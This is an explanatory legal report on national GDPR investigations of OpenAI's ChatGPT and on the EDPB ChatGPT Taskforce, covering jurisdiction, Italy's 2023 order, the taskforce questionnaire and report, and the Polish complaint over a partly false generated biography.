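# National GDPR investigations of OpenAI and the EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce

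## Why each country could investigate OpenAI on its own

In 2023, data protection authorities in several European countries opened separate investigations into ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. They acted under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a law on personal data that has applied since May 2018. An independent public body called a supervisory authority enforces the GDPR in each country; Germany's federal states also have their own. When a company has a base in the EU, the authority in that country normally leads for all the others. OpenAI had no such base in 2023, so no authority had the lead and each could open its own case. They coordinated through a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they are all represented. Ireland's authority took the lead in February 2024, after OpenAI had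 set up a company there. The cases led to only one fine, in Italy, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

### Where ChatGPT uses personal data

The GDPR governs the "processing" of "personal data" and defines both terms very broadly. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, even if that information is already on a public web page. Processing is almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing it. Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how the data is processed, which in this case was OpenAI.

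Personal data first enters ChatGPT through the training text. Language models learn from enormous amounts of writing, most of which developers gather by scraping, or copying public websites with automated tools. OpenAI told the Garante, Italy's supervisory authority, that over 99% of the data for the first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Garante reported this in its final decision in the Italian case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI said it left out websites with large volumes of personal data but could not exclude personal information altogether, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

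The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026, version for public consultation) make clear that the GDPR applies to scraping whenever the material includes personal data. The people concerned usually don't know that their data has been scraped, and the company may find it hard to tell whose data it holds. A model can also memorise and reproduce parts of its training text, which the EDPB treats as a further risk to those people.

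Users supply more personal data in their prompts. The Dutch authority gave the example of someone asking for advice about a marital quarrel or a medical problem, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's survey of the early cases, *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023). OpenAI also used these conversations for training unless the user opted out.

ChatGPT can also make false statements about real people. The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023) reports that when David Libeau, a French developer, asked ChatGPT about himself, it made up websites and events that he had supposedly organised. Such statements are still personal data, and Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

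Article 5 also requires controllers to be open with people about what they do with their data, to use no more of it than they need, and to be able to prove that they comply. Article 6 requires them to have a legal basis and lists six. The argument over training a model on scraped text was mainly about two of these. One is consent, which is hard to obtain from everyone who appears on a public web page. The other, which OpenAI chose, is legitimate interests. It applies only if the company pursues a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

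### How the GDPR reaches a company outside the EU

Article 3(2) extends the GDPR to companies with no establishment in the EU. It covers data processing related to offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A free chatbot with users in Italy and France fits the description of a service.

OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. It argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had found ChatGPT and were using it as a service. Until then, it said, it had not offered them anything or monitored anyone, so the GDPR did not cover the earlier training. The Garante replied that a controller must choose a legal basis before it starts processing, and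 that OpenAI should have done so by launch day at the latest. OpenAI's first draft of an assessment was dated 24 February 2023.

The wording of Article 3(2) gives OpenAI some basis for arguing that the GDPR did not cover its early scraping, because text collected years before the launch did not yet serve any product offered in Europe. The argument is much weaker for the period after the launch, when the model trained on that text was the product. This hardly affects who could investigate in the spring of 2023, because even OpenAI says the GDPR applied by then.

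### What an authority can do, and what sets it going

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every supervisory authority the same powers. An authority can order a company to provide information, carry out audits, and demand access to data and premises. If it finds an infringement, it can issue a reprimand, order the company to change its practices by a set date, have data erased, restrict or ban the processing, or impose a fine. Clyde & Co put the maximum fine for failing to answer the Garante at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Access to premises was probably of little use against a company with no offices in the EU, so written questions were the obvious tool.

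A company can contest a binding decision only in the courts of the country whose authority issued it, so separate investigations can lead to separate lawsuits.

Some cases begin with a complaint. Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to an authority, typically where they live or work. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and report back to the complainant, who can go to court if three months pass without news. France's authority, the CNIL, started from such complaints. It had five by mid-April 2023, including one from a member of parliament, according to Blocman (2023), in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*.

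An authority can also open a case on its own initiative, for instance after reading about a problem in the press. It then decides what to examine and has no complainant to answer. Italy's Garante and Spain's AEPD both acted on their own initiative. *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023) describes the Spanish step as a preliminary procedure.

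### The one-stop-shop

The GDPR's basic rule, in Article 55, is that each supervisory authority acts in its own Member State. Under that rule alone, a company with customers across Europe could face more than two dozen regulators over the same product, so the European Union added the one-stop-shop in Article 56. Under this system, a single lead supervisory authority handles the company's cross-border processing in cooperation with the others.

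Which authority leads depends on the company's main establishment. This is the place of its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices takes the decisions about personal data and has the power to put them into effect. If the company has only one establishment in the EU, the authority of that country leads. Article 60 then sets out the procedure:

1. The lead authority shares the relevant information with the other authorities concerned. These are the authorities of countries where the company has an establishment or where the processing substantially affects residents, and any authority that has received a complaint.
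2. It sends them a draft decision.
3. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks an infringement.
4. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision, which normally takes a two-thirds majority.
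5. Once nobody objects any longer, the draft binds all of them. The lead authority notifies the company, which must comply across all its establishments in the EU.

The company deals only with the lead authority. Other authorities can still take on a matter that concerns only their own country, if the lead authority leaves it to them. In an emergency, they can also impose provisional measures on their own territory for up to three months under Article 66.

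### What changes when a company has no EU establishment

The lead authority rules apply only to companies with an establishment in the EU. The EDPB notes in its guidance on lead authorities that the question of who leads arises only for cross-border processing, which the GDPR defines by reference to establishments. The company must have establishments in more than one Member State, or a single one whose activities substantially affect people in several. In early 2023 ChatGPT had users in many European countries, but OpenAI had no establishment in any of them. Its processing was therefore not cross-border in the legal sense, and Article 56 gave no authority the lead.

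Article 55 therefore applied, so each authority could question OpenAI, reach its own conclusions and impose measures within its own territory. Because no lead authority drafted a decision, the others had nothing to object to, and there was no dispute for the EDPB to settle by binding vote. An authority did not have to adopt another's finding of infringement, and it could continue investigating after another closed its case.

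The authorities still had to cooperate. Under Article 61 they must answer each other's requests for assistance within a month, Article 62 lets them investigate jointly, and any of them can ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question that affects several countries. But these rules do not require two authorities to reach the same conclusion from the same facts. The taskforce created in April 2023 had to fill this gap through voluntary coordination.

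### Italy acts first

OpenAI faced this problem within four months of launching ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source software library made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed paying subscribers' data, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It later told the Garante that it had written to everyone the breach might have affected, including 440 people in Italy.

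Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must report a breach to the competent authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported this breach on 23 March to the DPC, Ireland's authority. It was about to set up its Irish company and assumed that the DPC would pass the information on to the other authorities. The DPC followed up with questions on 13 April. The Garante nonetheless objected that it should have been notified directly, since OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach. The EDPB had already proposed requiring companies without an EU establishment to notify the authority of every Member State where affected people live, as JD Supra's *EDPBs October plenary* (2022) reports.

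The Garante learned of the breach from the press and opened a case on its own initiative. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), faulted OpenAI for not telling users or the people in its training data what it did with their information, for having no proper legal basis for training, and for giving out inaccurate information about people. It added that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. The order did not list the breach among its reasons. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy.

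The Garante's order took effect immediately and had no end date. If OpenAI had had a lead authority in another country, the Garante would have had to justify such an order under the emergency procedure of Article 66, which limits measures to three months.

After a video meeting with OpenAI's management on 5 April, the Garante issued its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April for the restriction to be lifted. It had to publish a proper privacy notice and show it to users before they signed up. It had to let people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training and have false information about them corrected or, failing that, erased. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interests.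 The last of the seven was an age gate. The other two conditions, an information campaign in the Italian media and a plan for real age verification, could follow in May.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT was back in Italy the same day, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) confirms. On some points, the company did less than the order required. It said it could not yet correct inaccurate information, so it offered to erase it instead. Its age gate relied on what users declared, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 if they stated that a parent had agreed.

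The remaining conditions caused more friction. In May the Garante protested that OpenAI had begun its media campaign of newspaper notices and an interview before agreeing the content. In September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify users' ages. The Garante's investigation meanwhile continued within the EDPB's taskforce, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports.

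### Cases open by September 2023

Other authorities began with questions and did not restrict the service. Their steps ranged from requests for clarification to formal procedures. The French and Spanish dates below come from Blocman, and the German and Dutch dates come from Clyde & Co. Most are the dates on which the authority announced its action.

- 30 March: Garante (Italy), on its own initiative, with the emergency order.
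- 13 April: CNIL (France), on five complaints.
- 13 April: AEPD (Spain), on its own initiative.
- 19 April: the authority of Hesse (Germany), with a request for information.
- 24 April: the authority of Baden-Württemberg (Germany), with a request for information.
- April: the authority of Rhineland-Palatinate (Germany), in coordination with the other German states.
- April: the authority of Schleswig-Holstein (Germany), likewise in coordination.
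- 7 June: Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Netherlands), seeking clarification about training data.
- September: UODO (Poland), on a complaint.

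## How the taskforce worked and what it asked OpenAI

### From a Spanish request to a taskforce

In early April 2023, before it had announced any case of its own, the AEPD asked the EDPB to put ChatGPT on the agenda of its next plenary, where all the member authorities take decisions together. An AEPD spokesperson quoted in Techzine's *Spain asks EU privacy board to review OpenAI’s ChatGPT* said that worldwide processing with a significant impact on people's rights called for coordinated decisions at European level. Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro treat the preliminary procedure that Spain announced on 13 April as part of the same initiative.

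The plenary met online the same day. Its agenda (EDPB, 2023) listed ChatGPT under "any other business", as an update from Italy. After hearing what the Garante had done, the members agreed that they needed to share information about such actions to enforce the GDPR consistently. They decided to launch a taskforce on ChatGPT, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). They also agreed to prepare a separate mandate on generative AI for one of the EDPB's expert subgroups. A source at one national authority told Reuters that the countries hoped to align their policies, but that this would take time.

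Nine months passed before the plenary spelled out what the taskforce was for. On 16 January 2024 it gave the taskforce three jobs, which the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) sets out:

- to exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their ongoing enforcement work on ChatGPT;
- to help the authorities coordinate what they told the public about that work;
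- to identify quickly the issues on which the separate cases needed a common approach.

The plenary also asked for a public report on the taskforce's interim results. The taskforce delivered it in May 2024.

### Members, confidentiality and limits

Authorities joined the taskforce voluntarily. The founding minutes record only that the EDPB's secretariat would gather participants from those interested. The law firm William Fry, in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, describes the taskforce as comprising every EU supervisory authority. If so, many members had no case against OpenAI. One of the taskforce's coordinators presented the report to the plenary.

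Little is public about the taskforce's internal discussions. The EDPB declared the plenary's ChatGPT discussion confidential in April 2023 and again in May 2024, when the report came up, so the published minutes record the outcome but little of the argument. The EDPB also redacts its minutes where publication could harm an ongoing investigation or its own decision-making.

The taskforce had no investigative powers, which stayed with the national authorities. It could not decide a case or bind its members.

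The EDPB has stronger powers in other situations, and it used them at the meeting that created the taskforce. The main item was a dispute over the Irish DPC's draft decision on Meta's transfers of Facebook data. Because Meta had a lead authority, the EDPB could settle the dispute, and it adopted a binding decision with instructions for the DPC. Twenty-seven EU members voted in favour and one abstained. OpenAI had no lead authority at the time, so the members could only agree to consult each other about it.

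### The common questionnaire

The taskforce's most practical product was a list of questions for OpenAI. Its members drafted the list together "as a possible basis for their exchanges with OpenAI", according to the EDPB summary reproduced in Privacy-Web's *Rapport EDPB over het werk van de ChatGPT Taskforce*. Each national authority was free to use the list, change it or write its own. The taskforce did not send the list itself, but The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that several national authorities did, each in its own case.

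A shared questionnaire saves work for both the authorities and OpenAI. It lets the authorities compare OpenAI's answers, so they could notice, for example, if OpenAI described its training data differently to two of them. A small authority can also ask the same technical questions as a large one.

The questionnaire forms an annex to the May 2024 report. The Irish law firm Philip Lee counted five pages of "very detailed questions". They cover the following subjects, among others, each of which corresponds to a duty under the GDPR:

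- Legal basis. Besides a basis under Article 6, OpenAI needs a further exception under Article 9 for sensitive data.
- Transparency. Article 13 says what a company must tell people when it collects data from them directly, as ChatGPT does with prompts. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as scraped websites.
- Security. Article 32 requires protection appropriate to the risk. The data breach of March 2023 had made this a practical matter.
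- Retention. A company may keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, so it has to say how long that is.
- People's rights. These include the rights to see one's data, to have it corrected or erased, and to object to its use.

The German authorities drew up their own questionnaire without waiting for a common one. According to the compliance news service DataGuidance, the authority of Schleswig-Holstein published it on 19 April 2023 after a freedom of information request. The EDPB had founded the taskforce six days earlier. Like the common questionnaire, the German one asked about legal bases and how long OpenAI stored data.

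### What an authority could do with the answers

OpenAI's answers to the questions on legal basis, for example, could help an authority reach a decision. OpenAI relied on legitimate interests to train its models, so an authority had to assess whether the interest was lawful, whether processing personal data was necessary to pursue it, and whether the interests and rights of the people concerned outweighed it.

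The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, was outside the EDPB but asked about the same test. In June 2023 it asked OpenAI for copies of any assessments that worked through the three parts or, if there were none, a description of how OpenAI had conducted and documented the test (ICO, 2023). It also asked for a complete list of the open-source datasets used for training, with any assessment of how much personal data they contained, and a list of everyone from whom OpenAI had obtained personal data.

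The test can be applied to OpenAI's answers to the Garante, described above. The first part concerns what OpenAI wanted to achieve. Developing a language model and offering it to the public is a lawful commercial aim, so OpenAI is unlikely to fail this part. But the aim has to be stated specifically enough to apply the rest of the test. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to privacy law for researchers who use social media data, separates the broad interest from the specific purpose. Building a useful chatbot would be an interest in this sense, while copying web pages to train a particular model is the processing that OpenAI has to justify.

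The second part is whether OpenAI could have reached its aim in a less intrusive way. OpenAI had told the Garante that it could not leave out personal data altogether. An authority could accept this and still ask why the model needed so much of it, and whether OpenAI could have removed phone numbers or skipped more websites and ended up with a model that was about as good. OpenAI could help answer that with a list of datasets and estimates of their personal data, but not with a bare statement that training requires a lot of text.

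In the third part, the authority weighs OpenAI's interest against the rights of the people whose data it collected. The text was already public and OpenAI had excluded some sources, which counts in its favour. But most of these people did not know OpenAI had their data, and ChatGPT could make false statements about them. The objection form that OpenAI introduced in April 2023 helps somewhat, but only people who suspect they are in the training data will use it.

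OpenAI first drafted an assessment almost three months after the launch, which an authority would miss if it asked only whether an assessment existed.

### What the members agreed on

The plenary discussed the taskforce's report on 23 May 2024, and the EDPB published it the next day. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024), the deputy chair said it was not an EDPB report, because the EDPB was mainly providing a platform for the authorities to work together. The report contained preliminary views, and each authority remained free to reach its own conclusions. Many readers still took it as the EDPB's position on ChatGPT.

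The taskforce began by dividing the processing into five stages, which Philip Lee lists:

1. collecting training data, by scraping the web or reusing existing datasets;
2. pre-processing the data, which includes filtering it;
3. training the model;
4. handling users' prompts and producing ChatGPT's output;
5. training ChatGPT on the prompts.

OpenAI needs a legal basis for every stage of processing, and the same basis may be easier to justify at one stage than at another. Unlike someone whose old forum posts end up in a dataset, someone who types a question into ChatGPT has at least chosen to use the service, and OpenAI can show them a notice and an opt-out.

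#### Scraping and sensitive data

The taskforce did not rule out legitimate interests as a legal basis for scraping. It said that safeguards could tip the balance in the company's favour, but that the company must prove they work. *The Data Brief*, a legal newsletter from 5 Essex Chambers, quotes the taskforce's examples of safeguards. A developer could set precise criteria for what it collects and exclude certain categories of data or certain sources, such as public social media profiles. It should also delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training begins.

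Scraping sensitive data is harder to justify because Article 9 prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to scraping covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The taskforce read it narrowly. Philip Lee explains that the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data available to the general public, so public accessibility alone is not enough. On this reading, the exception might cover a patient's post about their illness on an open blog, but it would not cover a neighbour's post about it.

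The taskforce also accepted that nobody can examine each item individually when a company scrapes on this scale. Together, these two views leave the exception with little practical use for training data, since a scraper cannot find out what millions of people intended. The remaining option is filtering, and *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) quotes the taskforce's suggestion to remove sensitive categories both during collection and immediately afterwards.

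Sensitive data is hard to filter out because it isn't always explicit. *PETLP* cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice under which data can count as sensitive if someone could infer a protected characteristic from it. A filter that looks for disease names would catch an explicit diagnosis but miss a post about waiting at a particular clinic. The taskforce did not set a standard for how much sensitive data a filter may miss.

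#### Fairness and transparency

Fairness in the GDPR means that a company must not process data in a way that is unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. The taskforce therefore concluded that OpenAI could not pass its responsibility on to users. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* reports that a clause in the terms and conditions making users responsible for what they type would not change this. If a user pastes in a colleague's medical details, for example, OpenAI still has to handle them lawfully.

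The taskforce was more lenient about transparency for scraped data than for prompts. Article 14 normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from another source, but it exempts cases where informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The taskforce thought this exemption could apply to web scraping if OpenAI met the exemption's conditions. OpenAI is in direct contact with the people who write prompts, however, so it must tell them if it will use their prompts for training.

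#### Accuracy and people's rights

The taskforce's clearest criticism of OpenAI concerned accuracy. It recognised that OpenAI processed the data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate information. But users were likely to take the output as fact, including information about real people. OpenAI therefore had to explain that ChatGPT generates text from probabilities and that this text may be biased or made up.

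In a passage quoted by Reuters, the taskforce wrote that warnings about ChatGPT's inaccuracy were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". For example, ChatGPT made false statements about David Libeau, inventing websites and events. A warning may make readers more sceptical of these statements, but it does not correct them. The taskforce's position was awkward for OpenAI, which had told the Garante in April 2023 that it could not yet correct inaccurate information.

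The members also discussed the same problem in relation to people's rights. According to William Fry, they noted that OpenAI encouraged people to request erasure when, for technical reasons, it could not correct their data. The GDPR gives people both rights, and erasing a statement is not always a good substitute for correcting it. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to keep improving the ways people could exercise their rights. It also reminded the company that it had to build suitable safeguards into its systems from the design stage on. William Fry's lawyers thought the report "merely scratches the surface" of this subject.

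### The question the report left open

After more than a year of work, the taskforce had explained which test applied to scraping and what could help a company pass it, but it had not said whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful. William Fry's lawyers wrote that businesses would need more certainty. Philip Lee called the report careful and measured, and "perhaps more accepting than many were expecting". The firm also noted that Meta, Anthropic and Mistral relied on legitimate interests to train their models, so the question mattered to much of the industry.

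The taskforce said it could not yet describe the results in full because the national investigations were still going on, Reuters reported. Its findings were a "common denominator" among the authorities. One of the coordinators told the plenary that the taskforce would keep discussing the pending legal questions.

This is a fair reason for not declaring OpenAI guilty, because an authority that announced its conclusion before hearing the company's defence would give OpenAI a strong argument in court. It is a weaker reason for leaving the general question open, because the authorities could have asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on scraping without judging any one company. At the same meeting, the EDPB adopted such an opinion on facial recognition at airports, which the French authority had requested. The members disagreed and settled it by a vote, with 16 EU members in favour, 5 against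 and 5 abstaining. Under Article 64 of the GDPR, authorities must take the utmost account of such opinions. The members only "took note" of the taskforce's report on ChatGPT and decided to publish it.

### From ChatGPT to AI enforcement

By 2024 ChatGPT had many competitors that raised the same legal questions. When the taskforce was about a year old, the EDPB's members voted 18 to 12 against extending it to other generative AI tools, according to Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*. The EDPB handled general guidance separately. In May 2024 its plenary approved the mandate on generative AI that it had agreed in April 2023 to prepare. In December 2024 the EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models, warning that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous because some of the data may remain in its parameters.

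The members changed their minds about the taskforce after DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, arrived. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the companies behind it to limit their processing of Italian users' data, and other authorities began to look into the service, much as they had with ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. At a plenary on 11 February 2025, the members agreed to extend the taskforce's scope to AI enforcement in general and to use it to coordinate their work on DeepSeek, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025). The EDPB (2025) announced this the next day as the creation of a taskforce on AI enforcement.

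The same plenary decided to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters. A standing team could shorten delays like the one in 2023, when the Garante acted against ChatGPT two weeks before the authorities first discussed it in plenary. National authorities could still issue their own orders, because the members specified that the team would not limit any authority's power to act.

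The EDPB returned to scraping in 2026, when it put draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI out for public consultation.

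## The cases in Spain, France, Germany and Poland

The taskforce could coordinate the national cases, but each authority had to finish its own. Outside Italy, little of that work is public. Authorities in Spain, France and several German states announced that they were looking into ChatGPT, then said almost nothing about what they found. The Polish case is much better documented because the complainant, Łukasz Olejnik, published his complaint online.

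### Spain

The AEPD opened a preliminary investigation of OpenAI on 13 April 2023 over a possible breach of the GDPR. Under Spanish law, the authority uses this stage to gather facts and decide whether to start formal proceedings, and the AEPD did not have to accuse OpenAI of anything specific. It acted on its own initiative, so there is no complainant's account of the possible breach.

The AEPD does not appear to have published any findings or opened formal proceedings. It may have found too little evidence to proceed, or left the matter to the Irish authority once OpenAI had its main establishment in Dublin.

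### France

The CNIL had received two complaints by 5 April 2023 and five by 13 April, when it announced its investigation. The first two came from Zoé Vilain, a lawyer who chaired Janus International, an association on digital issues, and from David Libeau, the developer for whom ChatGPT had invented websites and events. Vilain objected that OpenAI had not asked her to accept any terms of use or privacy policy when she signed up. Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained that ChatGPT had got facts about his life wrong. Less is known about the other two complaints.

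OpenAI could address Vilain's objection by changing its sign-up page, as the Garante made it do in Italy that month. Libeau and Bothorel raised a harder problem because the model itself generated the false statements.

The CNIL does not appear to have published a decision on any of the five complaints. It must keep the complainants informed, but neither side has to publish the correspondence. Its later public statements were about AI in general. In October 2023 it issued seven how-to sheets for developers, which Gawronski (2023) summarised for the Polish authority in *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint*. The sheets list false content about real people, which could harm their reputations, as a significant risk of AI systems. They recommend that developers assess such risks in advance and consider remedies such as machine unlearning, which tries to remove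 the influence of particular data from a trained model. Libeau and Bothorel had complained about similar problems, but the sheets are guidance and contain no findings on whether OpenAI had taken these steps.

### Germany

In April 2023, Hesse's data protection authority asked OpenAI why ChatGPT processed personal data and which sources its knowledge came from. OpenAI answered, but the authority wanted more detail and announced another 79 questions on 24 October. Gawronski reports that these covered the mass collection of training data and people's rights to see, correct and erase their data. The authority doubted whether people could lawfully exercise these rights in ChatGPT.

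The authorities in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein had also raised the matter with OpenAI in April. None of the four authorities appears to have published a conclusion.

### Poland: the false biography

In early 2023 Olejnik, an independent cybersecurity and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his own biography, and the result was partly false. It credited him with a 2020 paper called "What Web Browser History Tells Us About User Activity and Privacy", but the title and date were wrong. In another answer, ChatGPT attributed several articles to him that he had not written. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, by his lawyer Gawronski (2023), describes these errors and the emails that followed.

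The errors were minor and probably did little harm to Olejnik's reputation, so the case tests the right to accurate data largely apart from any question of defamation.

Olejnik also asked ChatGPT what gender he was and how it knew. It answered that he was male and said it had analysed photos and biographical sources. Gawronski presents this answer as a description of what OpenAI did with his client's data, but it is poor evidence because ChatGPT generated it in the same way as the biography, so it could be just as unreliable.

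On 27 March 2023 Olejnik emailed OpenAI to ask for all the information it had about him, whether from his user account or from outside sources, and to have it correct the entry about the paper.

OpenAI first replied that it had dealt with the matter by stopping ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote again, explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely word, which is not always the most accurate one, and that it warns users about this. It said it was "unable to change the information in the statement you have flagged", but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name if he wished. The two replies are inconsistent, since in the second OpenAI offered to do what it had already claimed to have done.

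The second email came with a document answering his request for access. It told him how to get copies of the account details, billing information, IP address, chat history and uploads that OpenAI held about him as a customer. It did not offer any data about him from the training text, although OpenAI acknowledged that this text included personal data. OpenAI said only that its sources were public ones, such as the internet, and third parties that it had vetted.

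Olejnik wrote back the next day to ask for the categories of data, the sources and the recipients. He had also asked for the logic behind any automated processing, which the GDPR requires companies to explain when they make certain automated decisions about people. OpenAI replied on 6 May that it made no such decisions because a human always writes the prompt. That reason is weak because the person who writes a prompt does not check how the model arrives at its answer. OpenAI may still have been right, because the rule covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a biography with a wrong paper title is unlikely to have such effects.

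Elsewhere in the same email, OpenAI wrote that it did make such decisions, a statement it later corrected. The contradiction looks like a missing "not", though Gawronski cites it as a sign of poor transparency. OpenAI's last email, on 7 June, gave general information about its models, data sources and affiliated companies.

### The complaint of August 2023

Olejnik then complained to the UODO. The English version of the complaint has the date 29 August 2023, although Gawroński (2023), in *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych*, the Polish text, gives 25 August. It accuses OpenAI of breaching four sets of rules:

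- Article 5(1)(a), which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing. OpenAI had allegedly ignored the GDPR when it trained its models and given Olejnik evasive answers.
- Articles 12 and 15, on access to one's data. OpenAI had left out the training data and had not properly identified its sources or the recipients.
- Articles 12 and 16, on correction. OpenAI had blocked his name instead of correcting the error.
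- Article 25(1), on data protection by design. OpenAI had released a product that could not respect these rights, and was in effect testing it on real people's data.

Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, is missing from this list, although Gawronski argues in the body of the complaint that OpenAI breached it too.

The claim about access is probably the easiest to prove. OpenAI acknowledged that it trained on personal data, but its reply to Olejnik covered only his use of the service. OpenAI might say that it cannot find every passage about one person in so much text. That would explain an incomplete answer, but not why OpenAI didn't say whether it had looked. On recipients, Gawronski relies on a January 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a company must normally name the actual recipients of someone's data. OpenAI had named only categories of recipients. When Olejnik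 asked again, it sent a list of the companies that process data on its behalf.

Olejnik asked the UODO to open proceedings and to make OpenAI comply with his requests for access and correction. He also wanted OpenAI to hand over its data protection impact assessment for ChatGPT. The GDPR requires a company to write this document, describing the risks and planned safeguards, before it starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Gawronski wanted the version history too, so that the authority could see what OpenAI had changed and when. He did not ask for a fine.

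#### Why the case belonged in Warsaw

The complaint also had to explain why the Polish authority could decide the case, because OpenAI's privacy policy already mentioned an Irish company. Gawronski argued that the one-stop-shop did not apply because the US company decided how ChatGPT used personal data. He cited the CNIL's January 2019 decision to fine Google. The CNIL had taken that case itself because it found that Google's Irish company had no decision-making power over the processing in question. Gawronski added that, according to EDPB guidelines, having only a representative in the EU does not trigger the one-stop-shop.

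The argument's weak point is that, to show that the GDPR applied, Gawronski treated the Irish company as an establishment of OpenAI in the EU. He cited Article 3(2), which covers companies without an EU establishment, but quoted the text of Article 3(1), which covers companies that have one. If the Irish company was OpenAI's only establishment in the EU, the Irish authority would be the lead authority under Article 56. The comparison with Google does not solve this, because Google had offices in several EU countries. Gawronski could more safely have argued that OpenAI had only a representative in Ireland and offered its service to people in Poland from the United States.

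### The UODO takes up the case

The Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) made the case public on 20 September 2023 in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023), which did not name Olejnik. Jan Nowak, the office's president at the time, said it would ask OpenAI a number of questions. The office expected a difficult case because the company was outside the EU and even researchers did not yet understand the technology well. Nowak also pointed to the EDPB's taskforce.

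His deputy, Jakub Groszkowski, said that the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's "systemic approach" to European data protection principles. The office would examine these doubts with particular attention to data protection by design. The case therefore extended beyond a single wrong paper title, because if OpenAI had built ChatGPT without any way to correct false statements, the same problem would affect anyone the chatbot wrote about.

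Olejnik welcomed this approach. In the supplement of 24 November 2023, Gawronski wrote that his client cared more about improving how OpenAI worked in future than about establishing past violations. He suggested questions for the UODO to ask:

- Did OpenAI's impact assessment deal with the risk that ChatGPT makes things up?
- Had OpenAI studied how it could correct personal data, and had it tried to build a technical solution?
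- Had it considered filters on ChatGPT's output, or machine unlearning?
- What did it do when it learned that a statement about someone was false?
- If it could not correct a statement, did it tell the person why?

He also proposed a meeting between the UODO, OpenAI and Olejnik, and suggested asking Poland's consumer protection authority for its view. The questions about attempted solutions are the most useful because OpenAI had said it could not correct the statement, and the answers would show whether it had tried. It is not publicly known whether the UODO asked them or what OpenAI replied.

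### Does the right to correction cover generated text?

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. In an ordinary database, the company can do this by changing the wrong entry. ChatGPT probably had no such entry for Olejnik's supposed 2020 paper. It produced its answer word by word from patterns learned in training, and if he had asked again, it might have named a different paper.

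In its answer, OpenAI relied on this technical difficulty and on its warnings to users. But a sentence about a named researcher's publications is personal data even when it is false, and Article 16 makes no exception for companies whose technology makes correction difficult. As the law is worded, the right to rectification therefore covers text that ChatGPT generates.

OpenAI has a better argument under the accuracy principle, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. It could argue that ChatGPT is meant to write plausible text, not to supply facts. But the taskforce considered this point in 2024 and still found warnings alone insufficient.

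It is harder to say what OpenAI would have to correct. Editing the training text might achieve nothing, because the false title may never have appeared there. Gawronski recognised in the complaint that ChatGPT can introduce errors while generating text, even if its sources are right. His supplement is less precise, because it describes the right to correction as applying to training data. OpenAI could also try to change the model through retraining or unlearning, but it would have to avoid damaging the rest of what the model had learned.

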